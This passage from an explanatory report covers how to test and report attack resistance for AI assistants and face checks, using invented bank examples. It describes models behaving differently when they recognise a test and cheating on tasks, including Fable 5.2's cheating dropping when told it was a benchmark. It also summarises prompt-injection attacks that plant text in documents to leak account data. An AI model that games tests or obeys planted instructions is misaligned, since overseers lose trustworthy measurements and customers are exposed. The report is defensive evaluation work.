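A fixed set of attacks can be used to check that an update hasn't made a model worse, as long as the set stays the same. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The later card gives 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports, which probably accounts for most of the increase. A reader who isn't told which version of the benchmark was used could think the model had become worse.

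### Prompt injection in the system cards

System cards are now the main public source of prompt-injection results, but developers report the results differently. The table shows results from the summer and September of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since then.

| Model and test | Attacker | Success rate | What a buyer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fable 5.1, three settings | Fixed set | 0.1% after one attempt, 0.7% after 10, 1.0% after 15 | Result with injection safeguards; the judge's error rate |
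| Anthropic Fable 5.1, coding | Shade, 200 attempts per scenario | 9.26% of attempts and 31 of 40 scenarios; with safeguards, 2.05% and 18 of 40 | Result after training the attacker on this model |
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks | OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red | 3.77% on average | Attempts per goal; share of goals reached; safeguards in use |
| Google Gemini 3.7 Flash, in Anthropic's card | The same fixed set | 9.2% after 15 attempts | Whether the public service had extra safeguards |

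The Google figure comes from a competitor's document, although Gray Swan ran the test. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best among other developers' models, most of which had rates between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those included.

Results also vary widely by setting. Nearly all the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 in the fixed set occurred when the model operated a computer through its screen, where the rate was 4.1% after 15 attempts. The gap was larger for the older Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports that, within 200 attempts, no attack on it succeeded in a coding environment but 78.6% did in a graphical interface. The bank's assistant reads documents and calls the bank's own software, so the bank needs results for that setting. NeuralTrust, a security supplier, notes a similar gap in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System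 Card* (2026). Sol scored a perfect 1.000 for connectors, which link a model to services such as email, but 0.910 for calling a developer's functions.

Those are robustness scores, so higher is better. OpenAI's card for the earlier GPT-5.5 reported only one such score, for known attacks on connectors, according to VentureBeat. A robustness score of 0.910 and an attack success rate of 9% could describe the same result, but a buyer comparing them may not notice.

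Safeguards can affect attack success more than the choice of model does. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Opus 4.8 as a browser agent succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. Anthropic runs its injection detectors in many of its own products. A bank that builds its assistant directly on the model needs to check whether it gets these detectors too, because without them the relevant figure is 31.5%.

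It isn't always clear which model a result describes. During the fixed-set test of Fable 5.1, Anthropic's classifiers passed 23% of the runs to an older model, Opus 4.8, including about half of the coding runs. Success rates were almost the same for both models: one of the 1,653 runs passed to Opus 4.8 succeeded, as did four of the 5,471 handled by Fable 5.1. The card also corrects an error in previous cards, which labelled some runs "without thinking" even though a changed default setting had let the model reason before answering.

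A result of zero successful attacks needs the same scrutiny. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browser scenarios. For the browser tests in its September card, Anthropic developed the attacks on Opus 4.7 and reused them on newer models. If it did the same for Opus 5, the result applies to attacks designed for an older model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, from later in September, says in its summary that the model performed about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every injection test.

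### What the test report must disclose

Much of the variation in these figures comes from choices that the tester makes before the first attack. A report should therefore state:

- whether the attacker used a fixed set or adapted to this system, and what it knew about the defences;
- whether people, software or both attacked, with their experience, time and computing budget;
- the attempts allowed per goal, with the success rate per attempt and the share of goals reached. The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63% with 100;
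- which safeguards were on, ideally with results for both settings;
- the tools and data available to the assistant, and the places where the attacker could plant text;
- the definition of success, the judge, and the judge's error rate in both directions;
- how much legitimate work the system refused or blocked.

Refusing a permitted request corresponds to rejecting an honest user in a face check. Anthropic's test of misuse in coding covers both malicious and permitted requests. Without safeguards, Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the malicious requests and helped with 98.4% of the permitted ones. Opus 5 refused 83.6% and helped with 99.7%. The requests contained no jailbreaks, so these results give a baseline for a jailbreak test.

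For the bank's assistant, an entry with invented figures could read:

Laboratory L planted text in documents uploaded to assistant version 2.3. The assistant could read the customer's messages, look up balances and send replies, but could not make payments. Two testers and an automated attacker knew how the document filter works and saw every reply. They had 20 goals, such as sending a balance to a stranger, and made 200 attempts at each with the filter off and 200 with it on. With the filter off, 312 of 4,000 attempts succeeded, achieving 14 of the goals. With it on, 24 of 4,000 succeeded, achieving five. The filter also blocked 18 of 1,000 harmless documents. A program counted the successes by searching outgoing messages for account data. Staff confirmed all 24 and read 400 of the other 3,976 cases, chosen at random. They found two successes the program had missed because the assistant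 had written the balance in words.

At a rate of two misses per 400 cases, the program would have missed about 20 successful attacks in all 3,976 cases, nearly as many as it found. The true success rate with the filter on is therefore probably closer to 1.1% than to the program's 0.6%.

### Models that recognise a test

A printed mask works the same way in a laboratory as in a bank, but a language model may detect signs of a test, such as an inbox full of invented colleagues, and behave differently. If it becomes more cautious, the test understates the risk. It could also become less cautious if it infers that nobody will be harmed.

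Models seem to be recognising tests more often. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored the transcripts of its behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a substantive choice. The figures for Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 were 36%, 35% and 32%. As cheema points out, the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed, so readers can't tell whether to adjust the other results upwards or downwards.

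A small experiment suggests how large the effect could be. In another LessWrong post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes giving models a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The post calls its findings very tentative, and resistance to planted instructions may respond differently from cheating.

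Developers haven't settled how to report gaming by language models, so rates from different developers are hard to compare. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI distinguishes "metagaming" from "oversight gaming". After publication, it removed a chart that compared its measures, to reduce confusion, and added examples of the model's reasoning to illustrate the two labels.

The bank can have the laboratory run a similar experiment on its own assistant. The laboratory repeats a random part of the attack test with a line added to the prompt announcing the test, then compares the success rates. A large difference means that the model's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested, so the main result may be wrong for real customers. A small difference is less informative, because the model may have responded to other signs of a test even without the added line. Realistic documents and account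 histories reduce that risk, so the report should describe how the laboratory made them.

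## Stating results and their uncertainty

The bank now has counts from several kinds of test, such as 24 successful prompt injections in 4,000 attempts and no successes in 200 presentations of inkjet prints. Before comparing them with a limit, it needs to know how far the true success rates could be from the measured rates.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the general standard for measuring biometric error rates, covers test size and uncertainty. It excludes deliberate attacks, but the same calculations work for attacks of a single species. The results don't apply to untested species.

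### What zero successes can show

If each attack has a probability p of succeeding, independently of the others, the chance that all n attacks fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which such a clean result would have a chance of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small rates the limit is roughly 3/n. This is the "rule of three".

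| Attacks, all unsuccessful | Upper limit (95%, one-sided) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 900 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

All 900 attacks on Incode's system failed. The laboratory used three species on two phones, so the upper limit on the attack success rate is 1% for each species and 2% for each species on one phone. Pooling all the attacks gives 0.3%, but that limit does not apply to each species separately. All these limits assume that the attacks were independent.

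*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to language models. AdvBench, a widely used test set, has 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answers to them could still give harmful answers to as many as one in 174 such requests. If it gave harmful answers to one in 1,000, it would still have a 59% chance of giving none on the test.

The rule doesn't fit a search in which each attempt builds on the last. Kaur counts an expert who sends a hundred messages, each based on the previous reply, as one trial. The value of a failed search as evidence depends on how often the search would defeat weak products and how often it would defeat strong ones. If it would defeat 90% of weak products and 10% of strong ones, its failure divides the odds that the product is weak by nine. If it would defeat 90% and 85%, its failure divides them by only 1.5. A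 laboratory can estimate the rate for weak products by attacking products it knows to be weak, but the rate for strong products is harder to estimate.

### When some attacks succeed

If 10 of 50 attacks succeed, the measured success rate is 20%, and the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 34%. At a true rate of 10%, the chance of ten or more successes would be about 2.5%, and at 34%, the chance of ten or fewer would be about the same.

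A common shortcut is to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives 9% to 31% here. With zero successes, the shortcut gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that the test proved the product perfect. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model tests, advises against this shortcut with fewer than a few hundred data points.

*Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide, includes a "rule of 30" for planning a test. Testers need at least 30 errors to be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. For example, with 30 errors in 3,000 independent trials, the true error rate is probably between 0.7% and 1.3%. The current ISO/IEC standard still covers the rule of 30 in an annex, according to the contents list from DIN, Germany's standards body.

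A contract should state whether a limit applies to the measured rate or to the upper end of its interval. Ten successes in 150 attacks give a rate of 6.7%, which is below NIST's 7% limit. But the test shows with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 7% only if at most five attacks succeed. The FIDO Alliance applies its limits for false matches and rejected honest users to the upper end of an 80% interval, but mentions no interval for its limits on impostor attacks. For remote face checks, the impostor limits are 7% for each attack species and 4% for all species together.

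### Repeated use of the same masks

A laboratory may make six silicone masks and present each one 50 times. If a mask is a poor likeness, it will probably fail every time, so the fiftieth failure adds very little to the first. The correlation ρ measures this dependence. At 0, the results of presenting the same mask are unrelated, and at 1, each mask either always works or never does. With n presentations in total and m per mask, the effective sample size is

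n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.2, the 300 presentations give about as much information as 28 independent ones. If all of them fail, the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%. More presentations of the same masks hardly help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 6 ÷ 0.2 = 30.

Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and that the effective sample size shouldn't be used in the formula for an exact interval. A beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from mask to mask, is more principled and gives an upper limit of about 4.5% with the same correlation. But if some masks work fairly often and the others never do, the limit can be about 11% at that correlation. A test with no successful attacks can't show which pattern is right, or even whether ρ is 0.2. A supplier should therefore estimate ρ from similar tests in which some attacks succeeded, and give the limit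 for several plausible values of ρ.

Under the beta-binomial model, making more masks can lower the limit even with fewer presentations. With 20 masks, 200 failed presentations give a limit of 2.8%, which is lower than the limit from 300 presentations of six masks.

The report should count items, people and sessions separately, because results that share any of these may not be independent. Ten masks of the same person share that person's face, and all presentations on one afternoon may share the same lighting, phone and tester. Attempts by honest users can be related in the same ways. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* recommends recruiting as many volunteers as is practical before collecting more attempts from each, ideally on different days.

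If some attacks succeeded, the laboratory can estimate the uncertainty with a bootstrap. A computer draws six masks at random from the original six, allowing repeats, and calculates the success rate. It does this at least 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This interval is rough with only six masks, and the method is useless if no attacks succeeded, because every draw gives 0%.

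Language-model tests have the same problem when many prompts are variants of one idea. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for related questions can more than triple the standard error, and recommends reporting both the number of questions and the number of groups they fall into. Suppliers can use the library described in *evalci* (2026) to calculate such intervals from a table of individual results.

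NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, separates a model's performance on a fixed set of questions from its performance on similar questions. For the bank's assistant, the 4,000 attempts give a fairly precise success rate on the 20 goals tested, between 0.4% and 0.9%. But the attackers achieved five of the 20 goals. If the 20 were a random sample, the share of similar goals that attackers could achieve with the same effort would be between 9% and 49%.

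### From one attempt to ten

If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 9.6% over ten attempts and about 50% over 69. *Accuracy Limits as a Barrier to Biometric System Security* (2024) uses similar reasoning to calculate how many users a database can hold before an attacker willing to impersonate any of them becomes too likely to succeed.

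If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 9.6%. The chance is lower if an attack that fails once keeps failing when repeated. Suppose one mask in 100 always works and the others never do. An attacker with one mask then has a 1% chance of success, however many times they try. With ten different masks, the chance is close to 9.6%.

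The chance of at least one successful attack is higher if the attacker learns from each failure. If the chance of success rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 1% on the first to 10% on the tenth, the chance of at least one success in the ten attempts is about 43%.

A laboratory can measure the success rate over repeated attempts, rather than guess it, by testing whole sequences of attempts. In each sequence, the testers make as many attempts as the service allows, adapting as they go. They then calculate the share of sequences with at least one success. The report should still give the success rate for first attempts, so that readers can see how much retries increase it.

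Certification results may not include the effect of a retry limit. The FIDO Alliance requires remote face checks to stop after five transactions, but recommends switching this limit off during testing. A product that accepts 7% of impostor attacks per transaction would accept about 30% of attackers at least once in five independent transactions. The report should therefore state the retry limit and whether it was on during the test.

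### What belongs in the denominator

Leaving out attacks that the app rejects as too blurred raises the success rate, just as leaving out non-responses does. The rate for all presentations suits an attacker who has only one attempt, while the rate for usable images is closer to the real chance of success for an attacker who can take another picture. The FIDO Alliance uses all transactions as the denominator and doesn't count a failed capture as a success for the attacker.

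Testers may also want to discard poor images themselves. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* allows them to exclude data only for reasons that they set in advance and that don't depend on the comparison scores. Without that rule, a tester could exclude every successful attack as irregular.

The share of victims impersonated should include only people who were attacked. If a laboratory recruits 20 people, attacks the 12 for whom it has good photos and impersonates three, the share is 25%, not 15%. This share is worth reporting next to the rate per attack because some people are much easier to imitate than others. The guide calls people whose references attract an unusual number of false matches "lambs". Nine successes against one lamb call for a different response than one success against each of nine people.

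The attack success rate should exclude pairs of faces that the software already matches without any changes, but the report should include the number of such pairs.

The numerator and denominator must also count the same thing. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model. For four of 328 prompts, the model produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, a rate of 1.2% per prompt, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the model had answered each prompt five times, and the card doesn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which matters more to users.

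Developers often appear to report harm rates without the exact counts behind them. In a preliminary review of nine developers' documents, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on attack success rates that aren't comparable. To claim an improvement, a supplier should run the same attacks on both versions, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success.

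### Thresholds chosen after the test

If a supplier sees the scores before setting the threshold, it can make the detector just strict enough to catch the most convincing attack in the test. The number of missed attacks is then zero by design, and the rule of three no longer applies. The supplier should choose the threshold using one set of attacks and honest users, then measure both error rates at that threshold with new items and new people.

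Repeating the test until the result looks good causes a similar problem. If each attack on a product has a 2% chance of success, the product has about a 5% chance of stopping all 150 independent attacks in a test. If the supplier commissions five such tests and publishes only the best, its chance of reporting no successful attacks rises to 22%, so readers need to know about all five.

Recalculating stored results for another threshold can also mislead. *Biometric Testing Best Practices* notes that volunteers may present themselves more carefully to a strict system and become careless with a lenient one. If the bank changes its threshold after the test, it should therefore measure again, with real people, the share of honest users who are rejected.

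### Attack results by demographic group

The FIDO Alliance offers an optional test in which the system must reject fewer than 6% of honest users in each age, gender and skin-tone group. The test covers only honest users, so a product can pass even if its detector misses far more masks of older people than of younger ones. A supplier should break down its attack results by the victim's group, and should also record the attacker's group in tests where the attacker's own face or voice can affect the result.

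Small groups rarely support firm conclusions. Suppose none of 50 attacks succeeds against one group and three of 50 succeed against another. The upper limit on the attack success rate is about 6% for the first group, and the interval for the second runs from about 1% to 17%. If both groups were equally vulnerable, all three successes would fall in the same group by chance in about one test in four. The supplier therefore can't claim either a difference between the groups or equal protection.

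To show an attack success rate below about 1% for each of six groups, a laboratory would need 300 independent attacks per group without a success, or 1,800 for each species. Few suppliers will pay for that, but suppliers can still publish their counts, which buyers could combine with results from later tests. The table should also include the percentage of honest users in each group who are rejected at the same threshold. Otherwise a group may look well protected only because the system rejects nearly everyone in it.

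### A model results table

The table lists the bank's invented results. All the face tests used the settings for real customers, with a match threshold of 60 and an alarm threshold of 50. The 95% intervals are exact and treat all cases as independent. Where there were no successes, the table gives the one-sided upper limit.

| Test | Count | Rate | 95% interval | Items or people | Attempts per case | Threshold |
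|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkjet print | 0 of 200 | 0% | Up to 1.5% | 20 prints | 1 | 60 / 50 |
| Photo on a tablet | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | 0.1–3.6% | 20 photos | 1 | 60 / 50 |
| Paper mask | 0 of 200 | 0% | Up to 1.5% | 20 masks | 1 | 60 / 50 |
| Silicone mask | 7 of 200 | 3.5% | 1.4–7.1% | 5 masks | 1 | 60 / 50 |
| Deepfake on a screen | 1 of 600 | 0.2% | 0.0–0.9% | 20 victims | Up to 3 | 60 / 50 |
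| Deepfake injected on Android | 9 of 400 | 2.3% | 1.0–4.2% | 20 victims | Up to 3 | 60 / 50 |
| Adversarial example, all model parameters known | 640 of 1,000 | 64% | 61–67% | 1,000 pairs | 3 attack methods | 60 / 50 |
| Prompt injection, filter on | 24 of 4,000 | 0.6% | 0.4–0.9% | 20 goals | 1 (200 per goal) | Filter at 0.8 |
| *Honest applications rejected* | 14 of 1,000 | 1.4% | 0.8–2.3% | 500 people | Up to 3 | 60 / 50 |
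| *Honest presentations rejected* | 32 of 1,000 | 3.2% | 2.2–4.5% | 200 people | 1 | 60 / 50 |
| *Harmless documents blocked* | 18 of 1,000 | 1.8% | 1.1–2.8% | 1,000 documents | 1 | Filter at 0.8 |

The interval for deepfakes on a screen ends just below the bank's limit of 1%. But the testers made 30 applications in the name of each victim. If applications for the same victim have a correlation of only 0.05, the upper end rises to about 1.4% under the beta-binomial model. The bank can say that the measured rate met its limit, but it would need to test with more victims to say with 95% confidence that the true rate does too.

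The prompt-injection interval has a different weakness. It allows for chance but not for counting mistakes, so the estimate corrected for missed successes, about 1.1%, falls outside it. The bank should print the corrected estimate next to the raw count.

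## How tested attacks differ from attacks in the field

The intervals in the bank's results table account only for chance variation, so they would be just as narrow if every fraudster used an attack that the laboratory had never tried.

Suppose a supplier reports that 1% of attacks on its face check succeeded in laboratory tests, and fraudsters then make 1,000 attacks on it. If 700 of these are of kinds that the laboratory tested, about seven of them succeed. If the other 300 are of untested kinds and 40% of them work, another 120 succeed. The total is about 127, but applying the reported 1% to all 1,000 attacks would give an estimate of ten.

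In general, if u is the share of attacks that are of untested kinds,

field success rate = (1 − u) × rate for tested kinds + u × rate for untested kinds

In the example, 127 of 1,000 attacks succeed, a field rate of 12.7%. A perfect defence against the tested kinds would prevent only seven of these frauds, while cutting the success rate of the untested kinds from 40% to 5% would prevent 105. The mix of attacks can also change, because fraudsters repeat what works. If untested kinds grew from 30% to 60% of the attacks, 244 would succeed, even though the product hadn't changed and the reported 1% was still correct for the tested kinds.

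The gap also has causes other than untested kinds of attack. Real attackers may have more time than the testers, or less access to the model. Phones, lighting and users differ from those in the laboratory, the tested check is used alongside others, and new attacks appear after the test. Some of these differences make the reported success rate too low, and others make it too high.

### Fraud cases against face checks

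DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026) reports that prosecutors in an Amsterdam case told a court that a man had used doctored images of his own face to get past ABN AMRO's identity check, which compares a selfie with an identity document. Some of the documents came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advert for a flat and sent a copy of their passport or identity card.

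In June, the court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. He also has to pay the bank just over €13,000, according to *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026), an item from the Dutch news aggregator Drimble. Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026) puts the number of accounts at 47 and adds that criminals used them for frauds such as posing as bank staff.

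ABN AMRO discovered the scheme because the perpetrator carelessly paired a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man in one application. The investigation that followed exposed the rest. If he had matched the documents and selfies properly, he might have continued for much longer. DutchNews.nl doesn't report whether he showed the images to a camera or injected them, so another bank can't tell which of its own tests would have covered the attack.

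In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates in their names. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) describes deepfake software, altered photographs, forged documents and a custom lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features during live video checks. The suspect used more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. A brief software glitch revealed his real face to the camera. SC Media doesn't report how many attempts succeeded.

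The attack with the lighting rig targeted the document check, so even a thorough test of the face check would have missed it. ANSSI and BSI's *Remote Identity Proofing for EUDI Wallet Onboarding* found in July 2025 that no standard existed for testing how well a service detects false videos of documents or false chip data. Many security features of identity documents, such as raised print or ink that responds to ultraviolet light, are meant for in-person checks and don't work well over video.

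Sometimes attackers use disguises much simpler than a deepfake. Vassilev and colleagues cite a case in which, according to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man verified fake driver's licences through the identity service ID.me while wearing various wigs, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. The wigs may have hidden that the same man kept applying. A test of masks and screens wouldn't cover this, because the face in front of the camera is real.

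Documented attacks on automated voice checks are harder to find. McConvey (2026), in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*, reports that criminals stole €95 million from the bank Fideuram using AI impersonation. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) cites a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer. Both frauds worked by persuading people, so they do not show how often voice-recognition systems fail.

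### What suppliers' fraud counts leave out

Court cases are too few to show how common each kind of attack is. Suppliers have far more data, but they sell the defences and can count only the fraud they recognise. ID.me, for example, counted more than 80,000 attempts in the second half of 2020 to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures or videos of other people.

Persona reports that basic virtual cameras accounted for over 80% of the injection attacks it found in the first half of 2026. They are among the easier injection methods to recognise, so their true share is probably lower. Attackers were nearly three times as likely to inject videos of real people as AI selfies.

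A particular customer may also face a different mix of attacks from the average. Coco Tang, a product architect at Persona, says that fraudsters tend to use high-quality AI selfies and injection against valuable targets, while other fraud rings use bots to launch hundreds of thousands of cheap attacks. A private bank with a few wealthy clients should therefore expect better fakes than a shop that offers a €10 welcome voucher.

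### Checks before and after the face check

A separate check can stop an attacker who has fooled the software. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) describes a suspected deepfake job applicant in Japan who submitted a real executive's identity and withdrew when the employer required attendance in person. A test of the video software alone would have overstated the employer's risk.

Account recovery can make the risk of losing an account higher than the reported success rate for masks and deepfakes suggests, even if that rate is correct. If a bank's helpline replaces a customer's face reference after a few questions about addresses and birthdays, an attacker can enrol their own face and then pass the check without a mask or deepfake.

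The bank can measure the combined effect by having testers attack the whole process, including the helpline. Multiplying the separate rates can underestimate the combined rate. If 5% of attackers pass the document check and 2% pass the face check, the combined rate is 0.1% only if the two results are independent. An attacker skilled enough to forge a passport convincingly may also make better deepfakes. In the extreme case, everyone who passes the face check also passes the document check, and the combined rate is 2%.

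### Less time and more access

Testers can be weaker than criminals in one respect and stronger in another in the same test. iBeta's testers have between eight and 56 hours for each attack species, while the man in Amsterdam opened accounts for months. More time would probably produce more successful attacks, so a short test makes the reported success rate too low. Limiting testers to a fixed set of tools also makes it too low, because a criminal can buy whatever currently works.

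A tester who has all the model's parameters has a large advantage over most fraudsters, so success rates from such tests, including the bank's 64% for adversarial examples, overestimate how often real attacks would succeed. With language models, it is harder to predict whether the test rate is too high or too low, because a model that detects a test may behave more or less cautiously than it would with customers.

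*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that real attackers use simple tactics and that security staff therefore give adversarial machine learning a low priority. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no real incident caused by adversarial examples. They then examined data from a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fake websites.

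When presenting the work, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) said that the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples in July 2022 alone, but Vassilev and colleagues give the number as 4,600. The vast majority of these samples were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest by hand and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the attackers used methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without optimisation.

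This is good evidence that simple methods work against a modern detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses calculated attacks, because the researchers saw only pages about which the detector was uncertain. They would never have seen a calculated attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless. They acknowledged this limit at the end of their slides, where their answer is "We cannot prove it (yet)."

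Later work hasn't settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and other researchers for this rather than reporting a new search. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker without gradients can still search by trial and error. Such an attacker may therefore still produce adversarial examples, though less efficiently.

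### Are white-box tests worth the effort?

One argument for white-box tests is that attackers improve. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. A test with full access to the model gives a better idea of the worst case, which matters if somebody steals the model or builds a good copy. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers trained a copy of the model in ProofPoint's commercial email protection and used what they learned to get past the real system. This attack was a demonstration, and no criminal is known to have used it.

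Critics reply that an attacker's copy of the model is rarely that good and that the money could go to more likely threats. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports about 13,000 tests of 14 attacks, which were less effective when the attacker's copy differed from the victim's model. Apruzzese and colleagues also stress that the model is often only one part of a defence. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them without seeing how each one responded.

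The number of queries an attack needs may not reflect the attacker's effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of the field, but the winning attack may have taken much more work. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human labour.

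Researchers may also be studying the wrong attacks. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) ask whether phishing pages that evade a detector still fool the people who visit them. An attacker who evades the detector gains nothing if the changes make the page look broken to visitors.

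The critics are right that the bank's 64% is nearly useless for predicting next month's losses. A laboratory that could run only one more test should inject stolen genuine videos. The figure is still very useful for deciding whether to put the model inside the phone app, where attackers could extract it. The objection about misplaced effort has also weakened since 2022, because AI agents can now attempt an adaptive attack on an image defence for a few dollars. Criminals can use such agents too, so their past preference for simple methods may not last.

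### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, measured how well detectors work on material that circulated in 2024. They collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that users of social media or the free detection site TrueMedia.org had flagged as possibly fake. The material came from 88 websites and included 52 languages. Staff traced original sources and looked for signs of manipulation to decide which items were fake.

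The table compares the AUC of six open-source detectors on this material with their AUC on the data their designers used. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Material | AUC on the designers' test data | AUC on the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| Styleflow | Video | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| UFD | Images | 0.94 | 0.56 |
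| NPR | Images | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the individual results in their paper imply about 41% for video. These percentages can understate the loss, because a detector whose AUC falls by half, from 1 to 0.5, does no better than chance.

Commercial detectors did better. Of 22 models from seven providers, the best reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Almost everything the best image model flagged was fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The providers hadn't seen the test material, and the versions tested dated from December 2024, so current products may be considerably better.

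The sample probably made detectors look worse than they would on average material, because people tended to submit items they couldn't judge themselves. The audio results, by contrast, favour commercial detectors, because when the sources didn't settle whether a clip was fake, the staff labelled it as fake only if it sounded fake and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Chandra and colleagues also left out files that a detector couldn't process.

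The size of the fall in performance doesn't transfer to face checks, because a political video on social media differs from a selfie video that a bank's app records while telling the user to turn their head. But the study helps explain why laboratory results may not hold in the field. Background music lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18% and raised the share of fakes they missed by 26%. A fraudster can add music deliberately, while a laboratory might test only clean speech.

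New forgery tools also reduced accuracy. Two video detectors were on average 21.3% less accurate on videos that appeared to come from diffusion models, a newer type of generator, than on other videos. After retraining on part of the 2024 material, the difference shrank to 5.4%. Retraining can thus recover much of the accuracy lost to a new tool, but only once the supplier has examples of the tool's output. Until then, earlier test results overstate the detector's accuracy.

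Detectors that scored up to 99.6% on an older dataset did much worse on the recent deepfakes in *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?* (November 2026), a benchmark that draws on more than 50,000 video clips. The study also examines the effects of lighting, covered faces and head position, which vary from one selfie check to the next.

*Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test on images that had deceived people, in which leading detectors' performance fell towards chance. It also cites a benchmark by Sumsub, a supplier of identity checks, in which simple changes in image quality defeated most open-source detectors. *VendorBench-100* (2026) notes that changes calculated to fool a detector can defeat even those that otherwise perform well, so a good result on material from the internet is incomplete evidence of robustness.

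Deepfake detectors may score well on a benchmark because they learn shortcuts from its dataset instead of signs of forgery. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) checks how much of each benchmark can be solved without any understanding of forgery. A supplier that quotes a benchmark score should say whether such shortcuts could explain it.

Test conditions also affect the results for honest users. If a laboratory recruits volunteers with recent phones and tests them in good light, while some customers apply on old phones in poor light, the reported rejection rate will be too low. The choice of phone alone can decide the result, as it did for Identy's system in the US government's tests. Tests usually understate the success rate of attacks too, because a real attacker can choose the light, the camera angle and the most vulnerable phone.

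Laboratory testers can also have better materials than a real attacker would. iBeta's testers had high-quality photos from cooperative subjects, which a fraudster may not have. But a fraudster who opens an account with somebody else's passport only needs to match the passport photo, and the flat-hunters in Amsterdam had sent theirs voluntarily.

### A table of known gaps

The report should list each difference between the test and the field, with its likely direction and the evidence for it. For the bank's invented test, the table could look like this:

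| Test condition | Field condition | Effect on the reported attack success rate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected material consisted only of deepfakes | Fraudsters also inject stolen genuine videos | Probably too low | Counts by Persona, an interested supplier that sees only detected fraud |
| Ten working days and €5,000 per route | Months of work and dozens of devices | Too low | Amsterdam conviction; Spanish arrest |
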